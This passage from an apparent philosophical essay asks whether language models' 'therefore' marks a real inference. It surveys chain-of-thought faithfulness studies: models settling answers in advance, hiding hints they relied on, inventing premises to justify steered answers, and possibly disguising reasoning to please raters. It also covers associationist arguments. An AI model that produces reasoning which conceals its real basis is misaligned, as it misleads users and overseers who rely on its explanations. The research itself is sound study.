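Removing the sentences with such words lowered performance by only 3.3 percentage points. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which researchers removed the ten most common reasoning phrases from 50 solutions, and the model trained on the edited solutions performed about as well. Both studies name phrases like "but wait" and "let me think again", so the experiments provide little direct evidence about "therefore".

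Li and colleagues' experiment with deleting whole steps is more relevant to the worry about style. After training on solutions with 67% of the steps missing, the model used reasoning words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, below the 56.7% it scored without any training. The model had picked up the style of careful reasoning, including many signs of second thoughts, and a user who saw only the text could not have known that its accuracy had not improved.

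The solutions with random digits suggest the opposite. They must have contained many steps in which a number did not follow from anything before it, yet the model learned nearly as much from them as from correct solutions. But replacing every digit cut the average score to 2.7%. The original model could already solve more than half of the problems, so it probably learned from the training how to organise work that it could mostly do already. Bad examples of "so" and "therefore" may do little harm to a model that has learned elsewhere what supports what.

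### Looking for support inside the model

The first three tests rely on the text a model prints, while the fourth examines its internal activity. One method is to train a probe, a simple separate program that tries to read some property from the activity. Researchers did this with board positions in the Othello experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss. To test for support, the investigator would train a probe on activity from arguments whose conclusions follow and arguments whose conclusions don't, then test it on arguments about other subjects. Success would show that the activity contains information about support, but not that the model uses it when it prints "Therefore".

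Researchers therefore also change the activity and see what happens. In activation patching, they run a model on one text, save its activity at a chosen place, and copy this into a run on a second text. Bhattacharyya and Wein measure the result by the difference between the network's scores for two possible words. At a temperature of 1, this difference is the same number as the log-odds, so their formula also applies to the invoice:

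effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

LD stands for the difference in scores. Suppose the investigator copies activity from the run with the 30-day term (the source, with log-odds of 2.71) into the run with the 60-day term (the base, with −0.69). If the log-odds in the patched run rise to 1.35, the effect is (1.35 + 0.69) / (2.71 + 0.69) = 0.60. The copied activity would account for 60% of the difference that the payment term makes to the model's preference for "Therefore". An effect of 0 would mean that copying the activity left the log-odds unchanged, and an effect of 1 would mean that it raised them to the source run's 2.71.

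Bhattacharyya and Wein copied activity between sentences with "so" and sentences with "yet", and measured the preference for "able" over "unable". In Llama 3, which has 32 layers, copying the activity at the connective changed the answer in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. Copying it at the last word of the prompt began to flip the answer around layer 15. The model seems to encode early on whether the connective signals a result or a contrast, and to combine this with the rest of the sentence later. Some layers also pushed towards "unable" and others towards "able", regardless of which was correct.

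*Discursive Circuits* (2025) uses a similar design to find the connections inside a model that matter for relations between sentences. The first sentence, such as "Bob is hungry", stays the same, and changing the connective to "but" should lead the model to prefer the continuation "the canteen is closed". The connections found using one linguistic theory's classification of these relations also worked for examples classified by two other theories. This suggests that models have some general representation of how sentences relate.

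Both studies start from the connective and trace its effect on what comes next. An investigation of taking would have to start from the premises and the conclusion and trace their effect on "therefore". It would also have to distinguish support from other properties that the activity might represent. In the imaginary patching experiment, the copied activity might represent only that the term is 30 days, or the date 2 April, which the model could have read off the foot of the invoice, or how plausible the conclusion is. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) analyses models' internal representations to explain why they confuse plausibility with validity. Activity would be a much better candidate for a representation of support if it raised the log-odds of "Therefore" before supported conclusions about invoices, marbles and roses, including implausible ones.

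Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activity in a chosen direction as it writes. Park and Lei compute the direction that would most increase the probability of the right connective, averaged over many examples. Their method makes the reasoning more accurate, but the direction may represent only a tendency to print connectives, since it is computed from their probability.

*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steers models along a direction derived from what their activity has in common when they process an argument in ordinary language and in logical symbols. Steering raised the models' use of "so" from 126 to 149 and lowered "because" from 123 to 101, while "therefore" hardly changed, going from 443 to 447. Phrases about the reasoner became rarer, with "know" falling by 33.5% and "conclude" by 9.1%, which suggests that a model can print fewer remarks like "we know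 that" without making fewer deductive steps. The steering may have left the use of "therefore" alone, or it may have changed where the word appeared without much changing the total. Finding out would require reading the arguments and counting how many of the 443 and the 447 introduced a conclusion that followed from the premises.

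## Testing whether the conclusion is drawn because of the premises

A model could print "therefore" only where the premises support the conclusion and still have reached that conclusion some other way, like the clerk who entered 2 April because the supplier phoned. To test the "because" in the Taking Condition, researchers change something that might have produced the answer and check whether the answer changes.

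### Three ways to fail the "because"

The "Therefore" in the invoice text could fail in any of these ways:

- The model had settled on 2 April before it wrote the premises, and would have printed that date whatever they turned out to be.
- The answer came from something the reply doesn't mention, such as "Due: 2 April" at the foot of the invoice.
- The premises helped to cause the answer, but in the wrong way, as in the story of the coffee stain. For instance, the two sentences might have helped only by giving the network more text to process while it worked out the date by some other route.

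The simplest test is to change the written date to 10 March and have the model write the last sentence again. The answer should change to 9 April. If it stays at 2 April, the premise makes no difference to the conclusion, so the "Therefore" does not mark a conclusion drawn from that premise.

The date is in the context window twice, once in the pasted invoice and once in the model's reply, so it matters where the investigator changes it. If she changes only the reply, the model may still print 2 April because it relies on the invoice. It would then resemble a clerk who miscopies the date into her notes but calculates from the invoice, and so still bases her conclusion on the invoice date. To find out whether the answer depends on the date at all, the investigator has to change it in both places and delete any printed due date.

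Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits this into separate requirements. The text is necessary if changing it changes the answer, sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it includes everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Reading the text can't establish that it is necessary. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a model can print a consistent series of steps whether it worked through them or added them to explain an answer it already had.

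### Changing the written steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early versions of these tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning each time. The researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. They found that the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

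The researchers also put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the whole population has at least four. The answer is 7.2%. After they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and wrote that the correct choice was "therefore" 4.67%. The answer after "therefore" depended on the premises, because altering one changed it, but it didn't follow from them.

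Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, come closest to the invoice test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. On mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation. On other questions they inserted a false statement or reversed a conclusion. The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights:

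| Questions | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The rows might differ because of the kind of change made, since the researchers altered numbers only in the mathematics problems. To check this, they also put false statements into the GSM8K solutions, and only 6.5% of these led Gemma to a wrong answer. Changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems led it to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

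When the model reached the right answer despite the altered step, it had either ignored the step or corrected it. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which. They used another language model to sort the cases, and the share it counted as ignoring the step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. Two human annotators always agreed on whether the error had carried through. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they found that it had in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the published labels. This was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K.

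Adding 30 days to 3 March is easy, so these results suggest that many models would print 2 April even after "The invoice is dated 10 March", as long as the pasted invoice still showed 3 March. That would be evidence that the model didn't use the written sentence, but not that it didn't infer the due date from the invoice. A model that prints "Wait, the invoice is dated 3 March" has corrected the error, as a careful clerk would. A better test would change the date everywhere it appears.

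### Why difficulty matters

A model that can get an answer straight from the question doesn't need its written steps. On a longer problem it can't do all the work at once, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. An error in one of them is then likely to make the answer wrong. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often a model gets the questions right, so a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Llama answered fewer questions correctly than Gemma, and altered steps misled it more often. Lanham and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with model size. On seven of their eight sets of questions, a version of the model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the version with 175 billion.

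Other studies support this explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that almost every response to difficult competition problems contains at least one step that lastingly changes the model's chance of reaching a given result, but a smaller proportion of responses to easier problems do. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models strongly favour an answer from the start, they mostly give the same answer with and without reasoning text.

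How much a step affects the answer also depends on its position. In Jia and Mu's experiments, altering a step a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a step three quarters of the way through. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that text after roughly the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning contributes little or does harm, though it tested only three models on three tasks. A "therefore" that introduces the final answer usually comes in that last stretch, so earlier steps may often have already settled the answer.

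Training may also affect whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 recent models and counted a step as necessary if the answer depended on it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and 24% on a set of medical questions. But two of the main tasks, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems, are easy for large models, so the low figures may be due more to the tasks than to the models.

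Comparing a model with its reasoning turned on and off doesn't show whether it draws its conclusion because of the premises it wrote. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had models press buttons that lit up red or green, then name the one button that favoured red. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the losses due to bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, and those due to badly chosen presses by 3.0 points. So reasoning mainly improved how the models used their evidence. Testing whether they drew their conclusions from what they had written would require changing the written steps.

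### Answers settled in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to predict five models' final answers from their internal activity just before they began to write their reasoning. The questions had two possible answers, for instance whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

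Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found changed answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Some of the resulting texts invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others gave true premises and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In the invoice example, a model might print "The invoice is dated 10 March. Therefore payment is due on 9 April" when the real date was 3 March, or keep 3 March and print 9 April anyway. However, they kept up the push until the end, so the push may have acted directly on the final words. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

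Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, succeeded in steering reasoning models' choice of whether to use a software tool. Their probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task never did. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available changed the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. The steered model first wrote that the request wasn't about volume, but then wrote, "Therefore, the tool call would be set_volume with volume 100." Here the conclusion after "therefore" came from the steering, and the sentences before it served to make the choice look reasonable.

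Two papers give reasons for caution about such probes. According to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe placed just before a model mentions a possible answer may only detect which answer comes next in the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) tracked a different kind of decision through a model's reasoning and found that it formed late.

Even if the model really does decide early, that need not be a failure. It has the whole invoice in its context window before it starts writing, so it could work out 2 April from the date and the term and then set out its reasons. People also reach conclusions before writing them up, and they can still properly use "therefore". It would count against the model if it settled on 2 April independently of the date and the term, but a probe can't detect that unless the investigator also changes them.

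### Answers from a source the text leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model can follow a bias in its prompt and explain its answer without mentioning the bias. For instance, according to Lanham and colleagues, the worked examples in a prompt could push the model towards an answer that its reasoning then justified on other grounds. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into test questions for reasoning models. Cox and colleagues summarise the result: the models revealed their use of the hints less than 20% of the time.

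Suppose a user pastes in the invoice and adds "My colleague says 2 April". A model that copied the colleague's answer could still print exactly the invoice text, and readers could find no error in it because the colleague is right. If the user instead wrote "My colleague says 9 April" and the model printed 9 April, that would reveal the remark's influence, especially if the model also changed the invoice date to make the argument work.

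More recent studies show that how often models fail to mention a hint depends on the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models cues that they had to work out before using them, for example by doing arithmetic. No model followed any kind of cue without mentioning it more than 30% of the time, even when it could have worked out the cue without writing anything. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured how often 15 models stated in their reasoning that they would adapt an answer to a preference. They did so less often when the preference came from a tool's output than when the user expressed it in the same words. A model that fetches an invoice with a tool may therefore be less likely to mention what in the invoice influenced it.

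If a model's reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the stated reasons may still have contributed to that answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. One of its tests takes answers whose reasoning had counted as unfaithful because of such an omission and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. Similarly, a clerk who checks the date on an invoice because the supplier phoned may leave the call out of her explanation, and the invoice may still be her reason.

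Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without planting any. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. A model might answer "no" to both. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and concluded with "Therefore" that the river is not south of the flat. When asked the reverse question, it usually answered "no" again, arguing that "south" means little for places so far apart. The first "Therefore" introduces a correct conclusion from good premises, and only the second answer suggests that the model leaned towards "no" independently of those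 premises.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. They found 13.49% of pairs unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All of these models are more than a year old. Rewording a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the cause would be bad memory instead of a hidden leaning. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models kept the same facts and changed the argument. The invoice version of the test would be to ask a model, in separate conversations, whether payment is due before 5 April and whether it is due after 5 April.

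The same researchers found another kind of gap in answers to university-level competition problems. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every exponent *n* for which a certain equation has solutions in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2 that didn't work, and claimed that after "careful examination" there were no solutions for any *n* greater than 1. The answer was correct, but one failed attempt is no reason to believe it. In a separate conversation, the model judged this step to be invalid. Its confidence must have come from something else, possibly a guess based on the usual answers to such problems.

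### Steps that help without being reasons

Premises might still influence an answer in a way that has nothing to do with what they support. Lanham and colleagues tested two ways this could happen. If reasoning text helps only by giving the network more processing, meaningless text of the same length should help too, but dots in place of the reasoning gave no better accuracy than answering without reasoning. If the help comes from information hidden in the choice of words, rewording the reasoning should remove it, but accuracy stayed about the same. The meaning of the sentences apparently mattered in that model.

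Worked examples in a prompt can help a model even when their reasoning is invalid. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) replaced the reasoning in such examples with nonsense, kept the final answers correct, and found that they improved performance about as much as valid examples did. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) explains why one would expect invalid examples to do harm, since they should teach the model to reason badly. As with the random digits in Li and colleagues' training solutions, the examples may mainly help a model organise skills it already has.

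Training experiments raise the question more clearly because they control everything the model has learned. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Palod (2025) trained models from scratch on problems with steps that a program could check. Models trained on steps irrelevant to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Position* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on incorrect steps worked better than training on correct ones.

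Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, show where this stops. They trained small models on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a manatee. Some models learned from solutions that belonged to entirely different problems. These models still answered 82% of the problems correctly, while every solution they wrote was about some other problem. They solved nearly all problems that needed up to four operations, but only 30% of those that needed eleven and 20% of those that needed fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, they did no better than a program that always answers zero. The invoice equivalent would be:

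> The parcel weighs 4 kilograms. The courier charges 5 euros per kilogram. Therefore payment is due on 2 April.

A model could print this and get the date right by working it out from the pasted invoice, without using the text it printed. Working out the answer without that text becomes harder as the problem gets longer, which fits the other findings on difficulty.

Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled the words within 10% of the sentences in the training solutions. The model trained on these solutions scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, and the one trained on clean solutions scored 58.0%, though none of the solutions the first model wrote were valid. This is less surprising given that most of the training sentences were intact.

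Even for the model trained only on correct solutions, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems followed invalid solutions. More than half of these solutions had no arithmetic errors but had other faults, such as using the wrong quantity. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a solution can use the wrong one and still get the right total. Suppose the goods in the invoice example also arrived on 3 March. A model might print "The goods arrived on 3 March. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date. Therefore payment is due on 2 April." A reader who checked only the numbers would find no mistake. Changing the delivery date to 5 March would show whether the model had relied on it.

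### What training rewards

Whether training makes reasoning text look like an argument may depend on whether graders see that text during reinforcement learning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues suggested that training on human ratings might lead a model to disguise reasoning the raters would dislike.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that two prominent published training methods avoid this. DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers and the right format, without considering what the steps contained, and Kimi K1.5's developers judged reasoning largely by whether it led to a correct answer. Such training gives a model little reason to write steps that merely look good, but no reason to write valid ones either. In Valmeekam and Palod's experiments, reinforcement learning of this kind raised accuracy without making the steps any more valid. Other methods reward individual steps,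 which can make the steps more valid if the grader can tell valid steps from plausible ones, but can otherwise teach the model to write steps that only seem valid.

The invoice text, though, is a reply to a user, not hidden reasoning. Human raters normally read replies, so they may have encouraged "Therefore" there even if nobody graded the model's reasoning text. If a developer doesn't disclose what its graders see, a reader can't tell which parts of an output the graders have shaped.

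### Why dependence is not enough

If the investigator changes the invoice date to 10 March everywhere and deletes every printed due date, and the model still prints 2 April, then the invoice date wasn't the model's reason for that answer. So a model infers an answer from premises only if the answer depends on them once the investigator has removed other ways of getting it. Without that proviso, the condition would be too strong. A clerk who calculates the due date from the payment terms might have copied it from the foot of the invoice if the terms had been missing, but she still infers it when they are there.

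If the answer does change to 9 April, the model may have inferred it, but the answer could also have changed for other reasons. The spreadsheet passes this test every time, and so does the habitual depressive, because his gloomy thought depends on the cheerful thought before it. *Why think step by step?* (2023) suggests that written steps help models because their training text tends to link neighbouring ideas, so a model can reach a distant idea through the ones in between. If a model used such links to get from "3 March" and "30 days" to "2 April", its answer would also depend on its premises.

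An answer can also depend on a sentence that gives it no support. Jia and Mu's alterations included confident assertions of a wrong answer, such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". If a model goes along with such an assertion, its written text has determined its answer without giving a reason for it. An investigator should therefore compare the effect of writing "The invoice is dated 10 March" with that of writing "Payment is clearly due on 9 April". If the two have the same effect, the model is probably deferring to its text in general.

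An answer can also depend on the premises without depending on the model's taking them to support it. To test for the second kind of dependence, an investigator could keep both sentences about the invoice but remove their support for the answer by adding a note that this supplier counts only working days. Thirty working days from 3 March end on about 14 April, so the sentences no longer support 2 April, and a thinker who had relied on that support should drop that date. A model that kept 2 April would fail the test. A changed answer would show that the answer depends on more than the two sentences, though a learned link between "working days" and later dates would have the same effect.

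## Whether a model's steps are associations or inferences

A learned link from "working days" to later dates would be an association, and a model that followed only such links could still pass many of the tests described so far. Gottlieb and colleagues think that if a model thinks at all, its thinking is probably only association. They reach this view by answering the broader argument that models don't think.

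### Whether a thinker must mostly reason well

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If a language model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a language model thinks, it is not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

A thinker is rational in their sense if most of her inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail its concluding belief or make it more probable. A model would fail this standard, they think, because its beliefs would be about pieces of English. If its conclusion were also about words, the inference could be correct but would have nothing to do with the invoice.

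Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences can produce states that represent the world, not just words, because it favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers.

The claim that thinkers are rational has less support. Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine an individual none of whose beliefs ever supports any other, and they say it would be better to assume that this individual doesn't think than that it thinks so badly. They don't treat the claim as true by definition, and they allow for the systematic mistakes that psychologists have found in people.

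Gottlieb and colleagues reply that anyone who is being irrational is making incorrect inferences, and is therefore inferring and so thinking. Stoljar and Zhang already accept that irrational people make incorrect inferences and that inferring is thinking, so the reply depends on whether an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. That an incorrect inference is still an inference also follows from theories of inference that otherwise disagree. On Boghossian's theory, the clerk who arrives at 3 April has still made an inference. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, a mind could make incorrect inferences because it has a bad rule built into its architecture, such as one that leads from "If payment is late, there is a fee" and "There is a fee" to "Payment is late".

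These cases show that a thinker can reason badly, which Stoljar and Zhang don't deny. The clerk who thinks that March has 30 days knows the rest of the calendar, and the pupil presumably got other steps right. Stoljar and Zhang could accept the whole reply and add that a system whose steps were never correct would not be inferring, so it would not even be irrational. Gottlieb and colleagues call such things "arational", a word they apply to a rock because it reasons neither well nor badly. They add that something arational might still think, by association.

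### How to recognise an association

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes associationism as a family of theories that explain why a creature's thoughts go together by its causal history. If a person has often encountered two things together, thinking of one tends to bring the other to mind. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor".

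A sentence can trigger associations that don't depend on its meaning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that reading "Ants are bugs" activates thoughts of microphones as well as insects. They would also expect the thought that something is not a brown cow to activate everything linked to "brown" and "cow", as if the "not" were missing. Associations also don't preserve truth. Someone may think of pepper because there is salt on the table, even if there is no pepper there.

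Associations are also hard to change by argument. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it afterwards, even once she learns that somebody had poisoned the fish and that lutefisk itself was not to blame. One way to weaken an association is extinction, which means repeatedly meeting one thing without the other. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell stops if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. The other way is counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard.

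Gottlieb and colleagues use a test from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, which counts a transition between two mental states as associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and giving reasons can't. "Directly" excludes brain damage, which could disrupt any kind of transition and so wouldn't show which kind it was. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum recommend the test as a way of measuring association but not as an account of what association is. They also note that some transitions that aren't associations may not be changeable at all.

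*Language and Thought* describes ChatGPT answering that a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short will move towards the lower side. For Gottlieb and colleagues, such successes don't settle whether a model makes inferences, because a capacity can involve inference without its owner inferring anything. The visual system has to work out what is in front of a person from ambiguous information, but nobody thinks that the person makes an inference whenever she sees something. Similarly, some component of a model might calculate due dates by a rule even though the model as a whole didn't infer them. It is harder to say what the whole is in a model's case, since a model has no obvious counterpart to the person who sees.

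### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider four ways of changing what a model does. They argue that only extinction and counterconditioning directly change a model's transitions between mental states, if it has mental states at all. From this and the test, they conclude that if models think, they probably only associate. They set aside newer methods, such as editing a model's weights, but suspect that the same analysis would apply.

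One way to weaken an association between words in a model is to continue pre-training. Gottlieb and colleagues' toy model has learned only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it prints "furiously" after "sleep". If developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it will gradually stop doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction, because "sleep" keeps appearing in the training text without "furiously".

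Another way is fine-tuning. A model that has learned from internet forums might answer users with "That's a stupid question." Raters give such replies low scores, training adjusts the weights, and the replies disappear. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning. The low score plays the same role as the dog's shock, and it doesn't have to feel like anything, because it only has to discourage the behaviour.

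Developers and users can also change the temperature, but this setting isn't specific to any one step, such as the step from "Where is Paris?" to "France". Gottlieb and colleagues compare changing it to wiring someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she tries to solve an equation, which wouldn't show how she solved equations before.

Gottlieb and colleagues consider the remaining case, chatting, the hardest for their view. A model can pick up a new pattern from its prompt. Shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it will match 4 with 9. They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association. But because the weights don't change during a chat, they think it is a stretch to say that the model is changed at all. They also argue that nothing a user types can become the model's reason for a conclusion. Their whole argument depends on this claim, because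 if a user can change a model's transitions by giving it reasons, those transitions aren't associations by their test.

### A correction to the invoice

Suppose the model has printed the invoice text, and the user replies:

> The supplier counts the 30 days from receipt. We received the invoice on 5 March.

The model should now write "Therefore payment is due on 4 April." If it does, the user seems to have argued it out of its earlier step from 3 March to 2 April, whereas no argument can stop the diner's nausea.

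One objection is that the user only supplied a new premise and didn't change the step. Perhaps the model adds the payment term to whatever day the term starts on, and so took the same step twice, once from 3 March and once from 5 March. But the same is true of the clerk. When the supplier tells her that the term runs from receipt, she replaces a premise and keeps her way of counting. People often respond to reasons this way, so if such a response doesn't count as changing a transition by giving reasons, many of the clerk's own inferences would fail the test. The objection also makes association less likely, because a step that adds a term to any starting day is not a link between two particular thoughts.

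A defender of the associative view has a better explanation. The words "receipt" and "5 March" may set off a different learned link, one that leads to 4 April, just as a dog can learn to expect food after a bell and a walk after a whistle. Since associations are blind to negation, an investigator can test this by varying what the user adds:

| What the user adds | Correct due date |
|---|---|
| The term runs from receipt. We received the invoice on 5 March. | 4 April |
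| The term does not run from receipt. We received the invoice on 5 March. | 2 April |
| The term on last month's invoice ran from receipt. We received this one on 5 March. | 2 April |

All three remarks contain "receipt" and "5 March". A model that answered 4 April every time would be responding to those words, whereas one that got all three right, over many dates and wordings, would be responding to what the remarks mean. A defender of the association view could still suggest that the model has learned links from whole passages to dates, and that these links happen to give the right date wherever "not" appears. But if an association can be that complicated, it is no longer clear what behaviour would count against the view.

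Floridi and colleagues mention tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models now, often accepted fallacious arguments unless the researchers asked them to criticise the reasoning. They see this as a sign that models lack a check on their own consistency. It also suggests that a request can change which steps a model accepts without adding a premise about the argument's subject. In the invoice example, the user might write "Check whether the date follows before you give it." If this stopped the model from printing an unsupported date, she would have changed its step without changing its premises.

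### Whether a remark can become the model's reason

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a reason that counts in favour of something from the reason that actually motivates someone. Being healthy is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child may eat them only to please her parents. Similarly, the supplier's terms count in favour of 4 April whoever reads them, but they are the clerk's reason for that date only if she relies on them.

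Philosophers disagree about what a reason of this second sort is. Donald Davidson held that it is a psychological state, so the clerk's reason would be her belief that the term runs from receipt. Others say it is what she believes, or the fact itself. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that on any of these views, she must believe that the term runs from receipt. They assume that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are encoded in its weights. A chat doesn't change the weights, so on this assumption the model can't come to believe the user's remark, and the remark can't be its reason.

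The assumption about weights is plausible for standing beliefs, such as the belief that March has 31 days, which a person holds even while asleep. But people also make judgements at particular moments. Gottlieb and colleagues count these judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs and desires, but leave them out of the argument about chatting. A clerk with severe amnesia could hear from a supplier that the term runs from receipt, judge that it does, write 4 April for that reason, and remember none of it an hour later. It would be strange to deny that she had a reason just because the supplier's remark left no lasting trace.

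If a model makes judgements of this kind, they can't simply be the text in its context window, just as a letter on the clerk's desk isn't a judgement of hers until she has read it. The activity that the network computes from the text is a better candidate, since it is different after the user's remark although the weights are the same. Gottlieb and colleagues require a relation to one's reason that is at least as strong as belief. A judgement seems to meet that requirement while it lasts, so their argument needs some further ground for denying that the activity could be a judgement.

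Looking inside the model may not settle this. Millière and Buckner list four conditions, proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein, for counting an internal state as a belief. It should track the truth, be consistent with related states, be readable by the same method on different subjects, and guide what the model prints. Investigators could test whether the activity produced by "The supplier counts the 30 days from receipt" meets these conditions. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probes for truth, the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues more generally that such methods are too fragile to show whether models have states like beliefs, and that the work should start from behaviour. If this is right, there is little evidence yet that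 a model has beliefs, or that any it has are in its weights and not in its activity.

The argument about chatting also applies to reasoning text, which models feed back to themselves, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains. Suppose a model writes "So the term starts on 5 March" and uses this line to work out the date 4 April. The weights don't change, so on Gottlieb and colleagues' argument the line can't be the model's reason for its answer. The same would hold for every line of a long and correct proof. This shows how heavily the argument relies on the weights being frozen, though it doesn't refute it.

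Gottlieb and colleagues consider a less demanding idea, that a user's remark changes a model's thinking rationally by directing its attention. They reply with Siegel's account, on which attention is open to rational criticism only if a conclusion controls it, as when a recruiter has inferred from a prejudice that some parts of an applicant's CV don't matter. To find out whether a model's attention is of this kind, one would already have to know whether the model makes inferences. This is a good reply to the suggestion that attention proves that models infer, but it doesn't support the claim that models only associate. That claim requires that chatting is not a rational way of changing a model, so it is unproven if nobody can tell whether chatting is rational in this way. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves end close to this weaker position, saying that chatting at best leaves the evidence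 as it was.

### What kind of step training can produce

Calling a training method "extinction" or "counterconditioning" describes how it works on a model but doesn't settle what the model learns. Teachers mark children's sums with ticks and crosses, which is a little like counterconditioning, yet many children learn to add.

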